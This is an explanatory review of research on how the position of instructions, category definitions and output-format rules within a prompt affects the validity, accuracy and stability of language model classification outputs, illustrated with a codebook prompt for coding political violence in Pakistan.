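# How the placement of instructions and output-format requirements in a prompt affect the reliability of language model outputs

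## What does a prompt consist of, and what counts as a reliable answer?

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a large language model, and the output is the text that the model produces. Many people now use these models for jobs that once required human coders or hand-written software, such as sorting news stories into categories, pulling names and amounts out of contracts, and marking survey answers as positive or negative. A prompt for this kind of work usually combines instructions, which stay the same from one run to the next, with material, which is the document, passage or data that the instructions apply to.

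Two common pieces of advice for such prompts are to state the key instructions both before and after the material (both-ends placement) and to require a fixed output format with a closed list of categories. Either practice might change which information the model uses, how often a program can read the output, and how often the answer is right. These three effects do not necessarily occur together.

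### Tokens and attention

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, but a rare word or a label such as VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION takes several. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, counted 1,614 words and 2,083 tokens in one set of category definitions, or about 1.3 tokens per word.

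The model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far, written p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁). Software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. A model asked to choose a category therefore generates the category's name token by token, and nothing in the basic procedure prevents it from generating a name that was not among the options.

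Inside the model, every token has a representation, a long list of numbers that the model revises layer by layer. The attention step carries information between tokens. For each token, the model computes how much weight to give the others and mixes their contributions into that token's representation accordingly. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If category definitions come before a news story, the story's tokens can draw on the definitions, but not vice versa. The answer's tokens come last, so they can draw on everything before them.

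### System and user messages

Programs that call a chat model normally send a list of messages, each with a role. The system message contains the developer's standing instructions, and the user message contains the request or the material to be processed. Software joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers at the boundaries, so an instruction in the system message is also near the beginning of the prompt.

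The roles differ in priority as well as position. *Prompt Engineering*, a copy of OpenAI's documentation, states that developer messages (OpenAI's newer name for system messages) take priority over user messages, and compares the two to a function and its arguments in a programming language. This priority is a tendency the model acquires in training, and the model can fail to follow it.

Real software mostly follows this division. For *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 prompts from public Python code on GitHub. Among the prompts written for the chat interface, 64% had two messages, and nearly all of those paired a system message with a user message. They also had a language model split the prompts into separate instructions and label each one by its function. The average prompt had almost seven such pieces. Slots for the input made up 16% of them,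 constraints 11%, and requirements on the output format just under 10%. Only 18% of the pieces expressed the central task, and the rest specified how to carry it out. These shares are approximate, since about 90% of the function labels were correct in a hand check of 100 prompts and the sample leaves out companies' private code, but format instructions are clearly an ordinary part of working prompts.

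### A prompt for coding political violence

The example used throughout is a prompt based on BFRS, a dataset of political violence in Pakistan that researchers compiled from news reports. Like most such projects, BFRS has a codebook, which defines the categories and contains instructions for human coders on how to apply them. Halterman and Keith rewrote the codebook so that a language model could use it too.

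The prompt opens with a role and a task. The model is to act as an expert political scientist, read the definitions and a news story from Pakistan, and write the label that matches best. This is followed by the rule "Use only the provided labels."

Twelve category entries follow, each with the exact label to output and a definition. Most also clarify what else belongs in the category and what does not, and give examples of stories that fit and stories that only seem to.

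The material comes after the entries. In the printed example, schoolboys demonstrate for the release of a detained student and meet Rangers (a paramilitary force) at a barricade, and the encounter ends in scuffles and firing. The entry for RIOT excludes clashes in which one side is a state force, and it puts a case of students against police under VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION. Someone working only from the category names might well call the schoolboys' clash a riot. The entries are meant to settle such cases by replacing the everyday meaning of a word with the meaning the researchers want.

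The prompt ends with an "Output reminder" to write the name of the best-fitting label "with no other text". Two sample answers show the layout, for instance "Label: ASSASSINATION".

From here on, a reminder means a short sentence after the material that repeats or points back to an earlier instruction. The reminder in the BFRS prompt repeats the request for the best-fitting label from the top of the prompt and adds a ban on extra text. The rule against other labels appears only at the top, and the labels themselves are mostly between the top and the reminder. In the journal version of *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2025), removing the reminder lowered one small model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, from 0.53 to 0.42. This also removed the ban and the sample answers, so the drop may not be due to the lost repetition alone.

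This prompt also has unusual proportions, with a median BFRS story of 28 words and a codebook of 1,614. Almost all the text between the top and bottom of the prompt is therefore definitions. Someone asking three questions about a 200-page contract would have the reverse, with short instructions around long material, so a finding about one layout may not apply to the other.

Researchers do not always treat the layout as important. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reuses the BFRS prompt, but its appendix prints the output reminder above the categories, next to the opening instruction. The wording is nearly the same, but the line no longer serves as a reminder because it comes before the material.

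### The reasons people give

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a model released in April 2025, recommends putting instructions at both the beginning and end of long material, because this performed better in OpenAI's own tests than either position alone. If the instructions appear only once, the guide recommends putting them above the material. It gives no figures to support either recommendation.

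Microsoft's *Write more effective prompts* says that repeating instructions at the end of a prompt may help because of recency, meaning that text near the end can have more influence on the output. OpenAI gives similar advice, but recency alone doesn't explain its results. If it did, a single instruction should work better below the material than above it, and OpenAI found the opposite. The companies may have tested different models or tasks, or repetition may help for a reason unrelated to recency.

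Researchers sometimes justify their prompts in detail without mentioning position. Nakamura and colleagues, who had 13 models repeat classification tasks from 14 political science studies, gave a reason for including each of six prompt components, but did not discuss where to place a component or whether to repeat it. In their account, a role supplies the relevant expertise, a definition ties the answer to the researchers' concept, and classification rules draw the concept's boundary. Label wording standardizes the vocabulary, a summary of the study supplies context, and an instruction to reason makes the model check the text against the definition systematically.

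The fixed format has a more practical justification. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) explains that the systems that receive a model's output need predictable fields and types. For example, a spreadsheet that counts riots by month cannot use a paragraph discussing whether an event was a riot. Depending on the task, the format may be a single label, as in BFRS, or JSON, a notation for named fields that programs can read. A schema, a formal description of the fields and values that an output may contain, can also include its own category definitions. In that case, some of the instructions are outside the prompt that the developer wrote.

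Nakamura and colleagues come closest to giving a reason for the closed list. Under the heading of label wording, they say that a fixed vocabulary keeps answers consistent across texts, so that researchers can add them up and analyse them. In their prompts, however, the "label wording" is mostly a list of related expressions, such as "Climate security threat" for the topic of climate security, while the permitted answers are Yes and No. They switched the six components on and off in all 64 combinations and found that including label wording raised agreement with human coders by about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is evidence about the effect of supplying synonyms rather than the effect of closing a list.

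There are also two ways to impose a format. A format request is an instruction in the prompt, which the model may fail to follow. Constrained decoding is a software mechanism that blocks, at each generation step, every token that would break the format.

### Four ways to score an answer

"Reliable" can mean several things here, and a prompt change that improves one of them may leave the others alone or make them worse. Four measures keep them apart:

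- The valid rate is the share of outputs that follow the requested format and can be read by a program.
- The rate of off-list labels is the share of outputs that name a category not on the allowed list.
- Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference label, normally one that human coders assigned.
- The flip rate is the share of answers that change when only the layout or format of the prompt changes.

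The table below applies them to ten invented answers. Each row is a different news story in the BFRS prompt. The required format is "Label:" followed by one name and nothing else. An answer in this format counts as "valid" even if the name is not on the list. The last column shows the result when the same twelve category entries appear in reverse order.

| Story | Reference label | Output | Valid | Off-list | Right | Output after reversal |
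|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RIOT | Label: RIOT | yes | no | yes | same |
| 2 | TERRORISM | Label: TERRORISM | yes | no | yes | same |
| 3 | ASSASSINATION | Label: ASSASSINATION | yes | no | yes | Label: TERRORISM |
| 4 | THREAT_OF_VIOLENCE | Label: THREAT_OF_VIOLENCE | yes | no | yes | same |
| 5 | DRONE_ASSASSINATION | Label: DRONE_ASSASSINATION | yes | no | yes | same |
| 6 | VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION | Label: RIOT | yes | no | no | Label: VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION |
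| 7 | TERRORISM | Label: ASSASSINATION | yes | no | no | same |
| 8 | RIOT | Label: MOB_VIOLENCE | yes | yes | no | same |
| 9 | ASSASSINATION | The gunmen came for the imam himself, so ASSASSINATION fits best. | no | no | yes | same |
| 10 | OTHER | This is not TERRORISM, because nobody planted the shell. | no | no | no | same |

The valid rate is 80%, the rate of off-list labels is 10%, accuracy is 60% and the flip rate is 20%. The answer for story 6 is valid but wrong. The program cannot read the right answer for story 9, so a researcher who counts unreadable outputs as errors would report an accuracy of 50%. Reversing the order of the categories makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, so accuracy stays at 60% and does not show that the order affected the answers.

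The valid rate depends on how strict the program is, so two studies can report quite different valid rates for the same behaviour. Halterman and Keith used a lenient program, which takes the first string in the output that matches a valid label. It would read story 9 correctly but record story 10 as TERRORISM, the one category that the answer rules out. Their example of the story about the schoolboys shows why they wanted some leniency. The model Mistral-7B produced VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION and then an explanation and a note, despite the ban on other text. A strict program would discard that output.

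Accuracy is less certain than the word suggests, because the reference labels are themselves judgements. Nakamura and colleagues coded 100 BFRS stories by hand with the same codebook, and their agreement with the original labels averaged 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.64 and 0.67. Some apparent model errors in such data are surely disagreements about the story or the rule. Comparing two prompts on the same stories with the same reference labels reduces this problem but does not remove it. When some categories are much rarer than others, researchers often report F1 instead of plain accuracy. For each category, F1 balances how often the model was right when it used the label against the share of true cases it found.

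The flip rate also needs a baseline, because answers can change between runs of an identical prompt if the software draws tokens at random. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven openly available models ten times on each text with random draws. For GPT-OSS-20B, the label changed at least once on 11% of the texts that human coders agreed on and 41% of those they disagreed on. For Qwen2.5-7B, both figures were about 2%. These figures are not directly comparable to an ordinary flip rate, which is based on two runs, because ten runs give a label more chances to change. But a flip rate of 10% after a change of layout could be a real effect in one model and mostly noise in another, and researchers can distinguish the two only by also running the unchanged prompt repeatedly.

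## Do models use the beginning and end of a prompt better than the middle?

The best-known evidence about position in prompts concerns the placement of facts in the material. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search system had ranked as relevant to the question but that did not answer it. The instruction was at the top of the prompt and the question at the bottom. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions and counted an output as right if a correct answer appeared anywhere in it.

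Given 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the answer was in the first passage, 53.8% when it was in the tenth and 63.2% when it was in the last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly, which is better than when the answer was in the tenth passage. Accuracy plotted against the answer's position is U-shaped, because the model used information near the beginning of the prompt (primacy) and near the end (recency) better than information in the middle.

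The shape varied between models. Claude-1.3's accuracy stayed between 55.9% and 60.1%. LongChat-13B scored 68.6% when the relevant document came first and 55.0% when it came last, which is closer to a primacy effect, and the smallest Llama-2 model showed only a recency effect. For most models, though, the U-shaped pattern remained when the researchers shuffled the distractors or replaced them with random passages.

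Liu and colleagues also tried putting the question both before and after the material, so that the model could use it when processing each passage. In a simpler test, the model had to find a given key in a list of random strings and return its value. With 300 pairs, repeating the question raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 45.6% in its worst position to 100%. With Wikipedia passages, accuracy changed only slightly, rising when the answer came first and falling elsewhere. This is probably because finding a key only requires matching an exact string, while answering a question also requires telling the right answer from plausible wrong ones.

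These models are long obsolete, and the findings had already changed by 2024. The benchmark *HELMET* (2024) tested models on facts placed at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start.

### The curve in 2026

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, repeated the 20-passage test on Vicuna-7B and again found a U-shaped pattern, with 62.8% for the first position, 51.3% for the fifteenth and 63.5% for the last. They also found weaker results for middle positions in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Both model families date from before 2025, so these results confirm the earlier finding but don't show that it holds for current models.

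Their account of how training can produce such a curve is more informative. Suppose a model learns from prompts in which one slot holds the answer. The best it can do is to weight slot j in proportion to

π(j) × F₁(xⱼ) / F₀ⱼ(xⱼ)

Here π(j) is how often the answer is in slot j during training. The ratio compares how typical xⱼ, the text in slot j, is of an answer passage with how typical it is of a distractor in that slot. If the answer is equally likely to be in any slot and the distractors come in random order, position carries no information and the best reader ignores it. But search results normally list the closest matches first, so the early distractors look most like answers, and a model trained on such prompts learns to discount the early slots.

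Ma and colleagues checked this by training Vicuna-7B on correct answers, with the distractors either in search order or shuffled. With search order, the model reached 53.3% for the first position and 67.5% for the last. With shuffling, it reached 62.2% and 65.3%. The position curve depends partly on the training data, so the next model may well have a different one. More training on long documents can also shrink the dip. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), Hunyuan-A13B initially had most trouble with facts 30% to 80% of the way through long inputs, but this weakness eased as training continued.

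Some tests of recent models find no dip in performance for material in the middle of the prompt. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports none for Claude, even when the prompt filled 97.5% of its context window (the longest prompt it accepts). Each query in that test named a drug, a target and an assay that together fitted only one fact, so the task was close to a simple lookup. Order can matter much more when many entries fit the request. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models chose promising steels from a long list of candidates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 entries, while Gemma 4 31B chose from a broader part of the list.

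### Moving a whole task

The largest recent differences come from an experiment that moved a complete task instead of a fact. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a school mathematics problem, placed at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was other problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. Each condition had 50 problems. The table shows percent accuracy at about 64,000 tokens, first with the problem at the end and then in the middle. The last four models are newer releases from the same companies as four of the first five.

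| Model | Among solved problems | Among unsolved problems | In unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 | 90 → 58 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 | 98 → 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 → 56 | 82 → 34 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 | 98 → 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 60 | 98 → 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 84 → 30 | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 | not reported |
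| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 | not reported |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 64 | not reported |

Among solved problems, three of the four newer models did about equally well in both positions, but among unsolved problems, all nine models did worse in the middle. A fall from 96% to 8% is too large to be due to chance, but with only 50 problems per condition, small differences could be. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 76% to 90% when the researchers reran one condition with a different random seed.

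Position alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy either. When the filler was unrelated prose, three of the five models tested lost at most two points. When the filler was other mathematics problems, 76% of the first five models' wrong answers in the middle position were the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. These models had apparently solved or copied the wrong problem. Ending a prompt with an unsolved filler problem makes that mistake easy, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar text may be a better description than sensitivity to position. They also never placed the problem at the beginning, so their results fit an advantage for the end alone as well as they fit a U-shaped pattern.

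The researchers then tried extra copies of the problem at 8,000 tokens, using the filler that had hurt each model most. Two copies in the middle raised Kimi k2.5's accuracy from 40% to 92% but left Qwen 2.5-7B's at 4%. One copy in the middle and one at the end brought all nine models within four points of their accuracy with a single copy at the end. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested fell 10 and 12 points short of that accuracy. A single copy at the end did about as well or better, so these results don't show that repetition itself helps.

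### When the end is the weak position

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, found that the last position was usually among the worst for the passage needed to answer a question. They gave models a picture, a question about it and a set of passages. With ten passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. Across three models and two sets of questions, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the right passage first than with it last. The gap was at least as large without the picture in all three combinations of model and question set that the researchers retested, so the picture was not the cause. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, still had a gap of 10.5 points.

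Many of the wrong answers came from the first passage, which is normally the search system's best match. To test whether relevance explained this, the researchers reversed the order of the distractors and kept the right passage last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then took a wrong answer from the least relevant distractor, now in first place, 73 times and from the most relevant one only 7 times.

Adding a second passage containing the answer in last place helped little when one was already in first place. On 240 questions that had two such passages, accuracy was 50.8% with one in first place only, 34.6% with one in last place only and 53.8% with one in each. The three-point gain over first place alone could be chance. This is compatible with the result for the mathematics problems, where the copy at the end greatly improved accuracy, because in both cases an extra copy helped most in the position that the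 model already used best.

Prompt layout may partly explain why the strong position differs between experiments. In *Lost at the End*, the question came before the passages and nothing followed them, whereas in the 2023 experiment the question came after the passages. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) ran a small relevant test as part of a comparison of transformers and state-space models. Transformers, the usual design, use attention to look back at earlier tokens, while state-space models carry forward a running state of fixed size.

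The comparison used ten passages and 800 questions from the 2023 experiment. The researchers measured primacy as accuracy with the right passage first minus accuracy with it in the middle, and recency as accuracy with it last minus accuracy with it in the middle. A transformer with 2.8 billion parameters had 5.2 points of primacy and 7.5 of recency. Two state-space models of similar size had no primacy (−0.1 and −1.8 points) but had 7.7 and 10.5 points of recency. The models also differed in other ways, so the state-space design may not be why these two had no primacy.

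In the small test of 200 questions, Behera and colleagues changed where the question stood for a state-space model. Putting it only before the passages cut recency from 7 points to 1 and gave 2 points of primacy. Putting it on both sides raised primacy from zero to 10.3 points, which is consistent in direction with the 2023 result, where repeating the question helped only when the answer was in the first passage. The drop in recency when the question came first also fits *Lost at the End*, although one state-space model is weak evidence about transformers. In a separate test, a different prompt template cut the transformer's primacy from 7 points to 0.5. A position curve therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and may not hold after the template changes.

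Length may matter as well. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, defined the recency gap as

recency gap = average recall in the last quarter − average recall in the first quarter

where recall is the share of planted facts that the model returns correctly. A positive gap means recency and a negative one primacy. They trained small transformers on sequences of 96 tokens. At that length, the standard version had a gap of −10.9 points. At 768 tokens, eight times the training length, the gap was +15.2. A version with an added gate on its attention output went from −15.9 to +0.2, but the average concealed a slope: its recall was about 22% for facts in the first tenth of the text and 50% for those in the last tenth.

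A shift from primacy to recency in long inputs would fit the *HELMET* results, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The models had about one million parameters and, despite the paper's title, were never run on a million tokens. At 96 tokens, the gap varied by 16.5 points between training runs of the standard version, which is more than the gap itself. Recall was also only 32%, and picking one of the four values in the text at random would give 25%.

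### From facts to instructions

The experiments with passages did not vary the position of the instruction. Liu and colleagues always put it at the top of the prompt, and *Lost at the End* always put it before the question and the passages. Putting the question both before and after the material is also not quite the same as putting an instruction at both ends, because the question specifies which fact to look for, while most instructions specify what to do with the facts.

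The results probably carry over best to category definitions. To code a news story with the BFRS prompt, the model has to use the right one of twelve similar entries, much as it had to use the right one of 20 similar passages. The lengths are also comparable, at about 2,100 tokens for the codebook and 3,000 for a typical 20-passage prompt. The model may therefore use a definition in the middle of the list less than the first one, and reordering the entries would test this. It would be a mistake to cut the middle entries for that reason, because, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out, a model can have trouble using text and still use it.

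A model only has to find and report a fact, but it has to obey a rule such as "Use only the provided labels" while generating the label. A model that could quote the rule perfectly might still break it, so a rule might be more fragile than a fact. But nothing in the BFRS prompt competes with the rule the way 19 distractors compete with one passage, which might make the rule more robust. We can't tell from experiments on finding facts which effect matters more.

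The mathematics experiment comes closer to testing instruction placement, because the researchers moved a task that the model had to carry out. Putting the task in the middle hurt performance most when the surrounding text contained other tasks. If instructions behave similarly, models would follow an instruction less reliably in the middle of emails or interview transcripts, which are full of questions and requests, than in the middle of a news report. This is a guess based on school mathematics, and surrounding the task with unrelated prose still hurt some models' performance.

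A high score at finding facts in a prompt is also weak evidence that a model will follow a rule placed there. Recent models find a described fact in very long texts almost without error. Yet when Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, showed Claude Opus 4.6 a list of four letters and asked for the second-to-last, it was wrong 27% of the time. If a model can be this much worse at finding an item by its position than by its content, even in a list of four, success at either task is little evidence that it will follow a rule.

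OpenAI found that a single instruction works better above long material than below it. Primacy is a doubtful explanation, because the model can also use an instruction above the material while processing every token of that material, and that alone could produce the advantage.

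## Why does the order of a prompt change what the model can use?

Because of causal attention, the order of a prompt determines which parts the model can combine before it answers. If the instructions come before the material, the model computes representations of the instructions without any information from the material, and nothing later in the prompt can revise them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the data that attention uses from past tokens never changes, so programs can store and reuse it.

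In the BFRS prompt, the twelve category entries come before the news story, so the model represents the RIOT entry the same way for every story. In the example about the schoolboys, that representation contains nothing about a detained student or a barricade. But when the model processes the word "Rangers", it can use the entry's rule that clashes with a state force are not riots, so its representation of that word can reflect the fact that decides the case.

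When the story comes first, the model has to represent "Rangers" without knowing which details will matter. But it reads the RIOT entry after the story, so the model's representation of the entry's exclusion rule can reflect that a state force was involved.

The answer comes last in both layouts, so the model has access to both the story and the categories when it answers. The order only determines which of the two the model can prepare before reading the other, and it may not do so. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) distinguishes building a compact representation of an instruction before the query from working out the instruction during or after it, and causal attention allows both.

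### A passage before or after the options

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how prompt order affects accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a passage. They tested 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families on four datasets, with four options per question. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the prompt gave the passage, then the question, then the options, and 54.5% when the question and options came before the passage, a gap of 14.72 points.

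The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones. Ok and Lee attribute this difference to length, but the datasets also differ in difficulty. Neither of the short ones left much room for a large gap, because the models were right only 39% of the time on one even in the better order, and 87% of the time on the other even in the worse order.

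Models may do better when the passage comes first because they see more prompts in that order during training. Ok and Lee tested this by comparing nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions. If such prompts were the cause, they expected instruction tuning to widen the accuracy gap between the two orders, but the gaps were nearly the same, at 14.7 and 14.1 points. Adding five solved examples in the passage-last order raised accuracy in that order by only 3.1 points. These results make instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but both versions of a model share the same earlier training, which could also favour one order.

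Models do not seem to lose track of the options while they process the passage. When Ok and Lee asked them to repeat each option word for word, the models succeeded 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

The explanation that Ok and Lee favour is causal attention. If f is the computation inside the model, the representations of the options are

f(passage, question, options) with the passage first

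f(question, options) with the passage last

When the passage comes last, the options' representations cannot contain any information about it. Ok and Lee conclude that the model has to compare the options with the evidence in a single step, at the position where it chooses a letter. This goes slightly too far, because the passage's tokens come after the options and can use information from them, so some of the comparison could happen there. Causal attention also doesn't explain why the gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was option A and only 9.9 when it was D, since neither option can use information from a passage that comes after it.

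If causal attention causes the gap, the gap should disappear in models with bidirectional attention, where tokens can also draw on later tokens. Ok and Lee found an average gap of 2.30 points for Flan-T5, which processes the whole prompt bidirectionally before generating an answer, and 0.02 points for three families of fully bidirectional models. The second figure is very weak evidence because those models were right only 21% to 24% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Better evidence comes from Dream, a model that generates text by filling in blanks over several rounds. Its two versions were right about 78% to 80% of the time in either order, with gaps of −0.4 and 1.5 points.

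FalconMamba-7B, a state-space model that processes text from left to right without attention, had a gap of more than 18 points. Left-to-right processing therefore seems to matter more than attention. But these models also differ in training, so comparing them is weaker evidence than changing one thing inside a single model.

### Changing what the options can draw on

Ok and Lee made such changes in all 21 models. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

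| Change | Order | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the options from drawing on the passage | Passage first | 69.3 | 42.5 |
| Replace the options' representations with those from the passage-first order | Passage last | 54.5 | 60.5 |
| Repeat the options after the passage | Passage last | 54.5 | 62.8 |

Blocking attention lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, much more than moving the passage did. In the per-model results, accuracy fell by an average of about 40 points for Qwen, 13 for Llama and 11 for Gemma, although the paper's main text reports similar drops for all three families. Several Qwen models fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. *Thought Anchors* (2025) notes that suppressing attention can make a model behave unlike it normally does, which may be why Qwen did so badly. The Llama and Gemma results are probably a better guide to how much the blocked connection matters.

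For the replacement test, known as activation patching, Ok and Lee ran each question in both orders. They copied the options' representations from the passage-first run into the middle and later layers of the passage-last run. Average accuracy rose by 6.0 points, with gains of about 9 points for Qwen and 7 for Gemma and a loss of about 1 for Llama. On one dataset, patching raised Qwen2.5-7B from 62.8% to 88.7%, close to the 90.6% it achieved with the passage first. This is strong evidence that some models use information in the options' representations to answer, but the Llama results do not support that conclusion for the Llama family.

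Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, and every model improved on average. The causal-attention account could explain this gain, because the model can draw on the passage when it processes the second copy of the options. But the second copy also comes right before the answer, and this test cannot separate the effect of that position from the effect of access to the passage.

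Step-by-step reasoning can also get around the restriction, because the reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt. It reduced the gap from 14.72 to 7.47 points, but accuracy was lower than without reasoning in both orders, at 58.1% with the passage first and 50.6% with it last. The gap shrank because accuracy fell more in the better order. Ok and Lee also scored these answers differently, by extracting them from generated text. The result is clearer for Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model, where reasoning raised accuracy in both orders and cut the gap from 11.8 to 2.0 points.

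The main experiments used models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Ok and Lee scored most answers by checking which of the letters A to D had the highest probability. A model scored this way could not break the format or name a fifth option, so the results don't measure how often models would do either when writing out their answers.

The order still mattered when ten of the models wrote free-form answers. Their average score for word overlap with the reference answer was 61.2 with the passage before the question, 49.5 with it after, and 17.3 with no passage. Ok and Lee are right that the passage becomes invisible to the options, but the models clearly still used it.

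The BFRS prompt puts its categories before the story, the order that did worse in these experiments. The effect may be smaller for this prompt because the stories are very short and the category entries are general definitions rather than claims about a particular passage. Moving the entries below the story would be an easy test.

### When the question comes first

An instruction above the material can shape how the model represents that material, an advantage missing from Ok and Lee's account. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) tested both sides of this trade-off in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, using models that answer questions about images. These models convert an image into hundreds of tokens, so the image serves as the material.

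Four of the five models did better with the question after the image, and the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, did about equally well in both orders. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1% with the question after the image and 27.0% with it before, on a measure that gives credit for a group of related questions only if every answer is right.

Placing the question before the image affected the image's representations. Abhinandan and colleagues compared these representations with those of the same image shown alone, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.86 with the question before the image and 0.91 with the question after it. A question after the image could not have caused the drop below 1, and the researchers attribute that drop to the system message.

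They then used 250 pairs of yes/no questions to test Qwen3-VL-8B while blocking its answer position from drawing directly on either the question or the image. With the question after the image, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and blocking the image did not lower it. With the question first, blocking the question made almost no difference and blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Blocking a random stretch of text of the same size had little effect in either order, which makes it less likely that the drops came from blocking in general disrupting the model.

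This is causal evidence that the order changes what the answer position uses directly. The model may still have used a question placed first, because the question could affect the answer through the image tokens in between. The two orders had almost the same accuracy on these 250 pairs before any blocking, so the test is better evidence of how the model reached its answers than of why one order did better elsewhere.

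If text works in the same way, an instruction above a long contract could help the model pick out the relevant clauses but have little direct effect on the final answer. The better position would then depend on the task. This might be why OpenAI recommends putting a single instruction above long material while Ok and Lee found that options work better below it, though nobody has tested this explanation on OpenAI's models.

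### Why the beginning and end can have an advantage

The restriction on what tokens can draw on does not by itself explain the U-shaped curve. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how causal attention can produce primacy in a model with many layers.

Take three tokens, and suppose that each draws equally on itself and everything before it. After one layer, each token accounts for a third of the last token's representation. The next layer mixes the new representations, which already contain the first token. It makes up all of its own representation, half of the second token's and a third of the last one's. Its share of the last token's representation is now

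(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 61%

The second token's share is 28% and the last token's is 11%. Under Wu and colleagues' assumptions, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about.

Position encodings, which give the model information about the order of tokens, can have the opposite effect. Many of them reduce attention between distant tokens. If attention weakens exponentially at a rate m per token, Wu and colleagues' formula puts the greatest influence after t layers at a distance of about

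x* = t / (eᵐ − 1)

With m = 0.1, this is 95 tokens back for t = 10 and 285 tokens back for t = 30. More layers move the peak towards the beginning of the prompt, and stronger decay moves it towards the end. Rotary position encoding, which Qwen models use, has a similar but weaker decay.

This theory does not match trained models very well, because influence in those models does not collapse onto the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections to the theory. Through these connections, each layer adds its output to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it. The last tokens therefore keep more of their own content, which favours the end of the prompt.

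The researchers compared their predictions with the measured influence of each position in ten models, the largest with 176 billion parameters. Influence means how much a small change to an input token would change the probability of the predicted next token. The average error (0 is a perfect match) was 0.62 when the predictions left out residual connections and 0.09 when they included them. The predicted curves were often U-shaped. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the contribution of attention in six models, primacy and recency shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. This supports their account of influence, but they leave open whether it explains accuracy.

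*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) goes further and calls the weak middle structurally inevitable, partly because it deepened over the first 100 training steps. This claim is hard to reconcile with the recent models that show no dip and experiments that changed the training data. Ma and colleagues flattened the curve by shuffling distractors during training. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments with small networks, a U-shape appeared only when the training answers were concentrated at the first and last positions.

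In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while models that had to recall only the last few words recalled the latest words best. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks showed a U-shaped curve, with better recall at the start and end of the list than in the middle, but a newer Llama model still recalled almost everything. A model with a bidirectional encoder showed no advantage for early words after training to recall whole lists. The architecture probably gives a model an initial bias that training can strengthen or offset.

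### Attention weight and influence

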